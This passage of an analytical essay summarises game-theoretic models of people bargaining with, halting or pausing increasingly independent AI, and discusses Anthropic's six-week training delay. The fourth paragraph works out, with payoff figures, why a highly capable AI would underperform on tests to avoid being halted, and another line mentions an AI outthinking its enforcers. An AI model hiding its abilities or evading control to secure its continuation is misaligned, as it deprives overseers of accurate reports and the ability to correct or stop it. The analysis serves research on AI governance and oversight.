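A binding promise could prevent this waste. If the AI could commit to leaving people 40 after the change, they would gain 5 and the AI would gain 45. Mohseni proves that if the AI can make such a promise, people halt only when no later division would make one side better off without making the other worse off. In the model, people who would halt at some level of AI independence, bargaining weight and harm from failed talks would also halt at any higher level.

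The terms of the promise depend on when the two sides negotiate it. If they bargain while their weights are equal and people can still halt, each side's fallback is what it would get from a halt, 35 for people and 65 for the AI. They split the 50 beyond those fallbacks equally, so people get 60. People get only 40 if they wait until the AI's weight is 0.9 but can still halt, and 28 if they wait until they can no longer halt. Mohseni therefore recommends binding the AI early, though any device for doing so would also have to hold an AI that might later outthink its enforcers.

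An AI that cares about people can make a halt more likely. Mohseni computes an example with many combinations of later independence and bargaining weight. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, people halt wastefully in 65% of the combinations. With an alignment of 0.8 out of 1, the figure rises to 86%, because the AI gives people a better deal at first and they have more to lose. It falls to 43% at an alignment of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

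People would also need to know when to halt. Mohseni shows that if they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to perform badly on tests. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the AI, and testers would catch it hiding its abilities 40% of the time. It would hide them if doing so reduced its payoff by less than 60. If highly capable AI is rare enough that people let apparently weak systems continue, every highly capable AI hides its abilities. This includes an AI that cares about people, so catching an AI hiding its abilities doesn't prove that it is hostile. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

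### What does a pause buy?

Unlike Mohseni's halt, which preserves the present deal, a pause only postpones the next deal. In the two-period example, people who pause AI for a year and do nothing else face the same choice when it ends, between 1.17 from fighting and 1.09 from peace. The pause solves the problem only if it lasts until their later chance of winning has risen from 0.1 to about 0.19. If adaptation added 0.03 a year, this would take three years.

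Actual pauses have been much shorter. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

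In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Most of the six weeks is probably lost because Anthropic's other research continues and its rivals keep training. If adaptation raises the later human chance by 0.03 a year, three days of it would add about 0.00025.

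That comparison leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better security could make its models harder to steal, and better alignment would reduce how much leverage people needed. The delay also shows that a leading company can hold back before an accident forces it to. But it is a weak commitment, because Anthropic could start its training run whenever it chose. The troop cuts that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1988 were harder to reverse, because rebuilding a force of 500,000 men takes a long time. According to Chadefaux, those cuts made a surprise attack in Europe almost impossible.

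Rival companies and governments would have to agree to a pause of several years, and they would face a commitment problem of their own. Each could gain by restarting before the others, and would be more tempted to if it suspected the others of training AI in secret. They would need a way to check one another's data centers as reliably as the naval powers of 1922 could count one another's battleships.
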